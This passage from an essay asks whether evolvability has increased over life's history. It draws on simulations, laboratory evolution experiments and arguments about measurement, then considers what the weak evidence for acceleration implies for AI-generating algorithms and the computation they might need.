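In *Evolvability Is Inevitable*, Lehman and Stanley (2013) say it is unresolved why evolvability appears to have increased over time. Their simulations show that it can rise without any pressure to adapt. More evolvable lineages spread through the range of possible forms faster and are more likely to found populations in unoccupied niches. Evolvable organisms then become more common even if evolvability never helps them outcompete others. An increase in evolvability therefore doesn't by itself show that selection favored it or that adaptation has accelerated.

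Evolvability is also hard to measure because it has many definitions, as Ogbunugafor (2023) notes in *Mutations that enhance evolvability may open doors to faster adaptation*. A count of new species, a change in body size and a gain in fitness can each give a different rate of evolution. Even if one of these rates rose, the cause could be external. Mills and colleagues explain the late arrival of humans by slow changes in Earth's surface, and a burst of new animal forms might likewise follow from more oxygen or from empty habitats. Because there is only one history of life, we can't compare it with one in which evolvability stayed constant.

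Laboratory populations allow proper comparisons, and they show that evolvability can speed up particular adaptations, as in the *Pseudomonas* lineages with the mutable gene. They do not show that the rate of adaptation keeps rising. In the long-term *E. coli* populations, for example, fitness gains shrank over time. The outcome could differ over billions of years, since rare changes in development may matter more than anything observable in a laboratory, but no one has measured such an effect.

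Even if the evolutionary search that produced the human mind never sped up much, the existence-proof argument for AI-generating algorithms holds, because it requires only that a simple search once produced intelligence. But biology then gives no grounds for assuming that such a search accelerates, either in that argument or in estimates of how much computation these algorithms would need. In that case, the computation evolution used is what a slow search needs, and any reduction has to come from what engineers add.

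The lack of biological evidence for acceleration is only weak evidence against it in AI. Evolution had no designer to reward later learning, and no editor to read a list of failures and send a correction to every organism. These differences could make improvement compound in AI even though it did not in bacteria.
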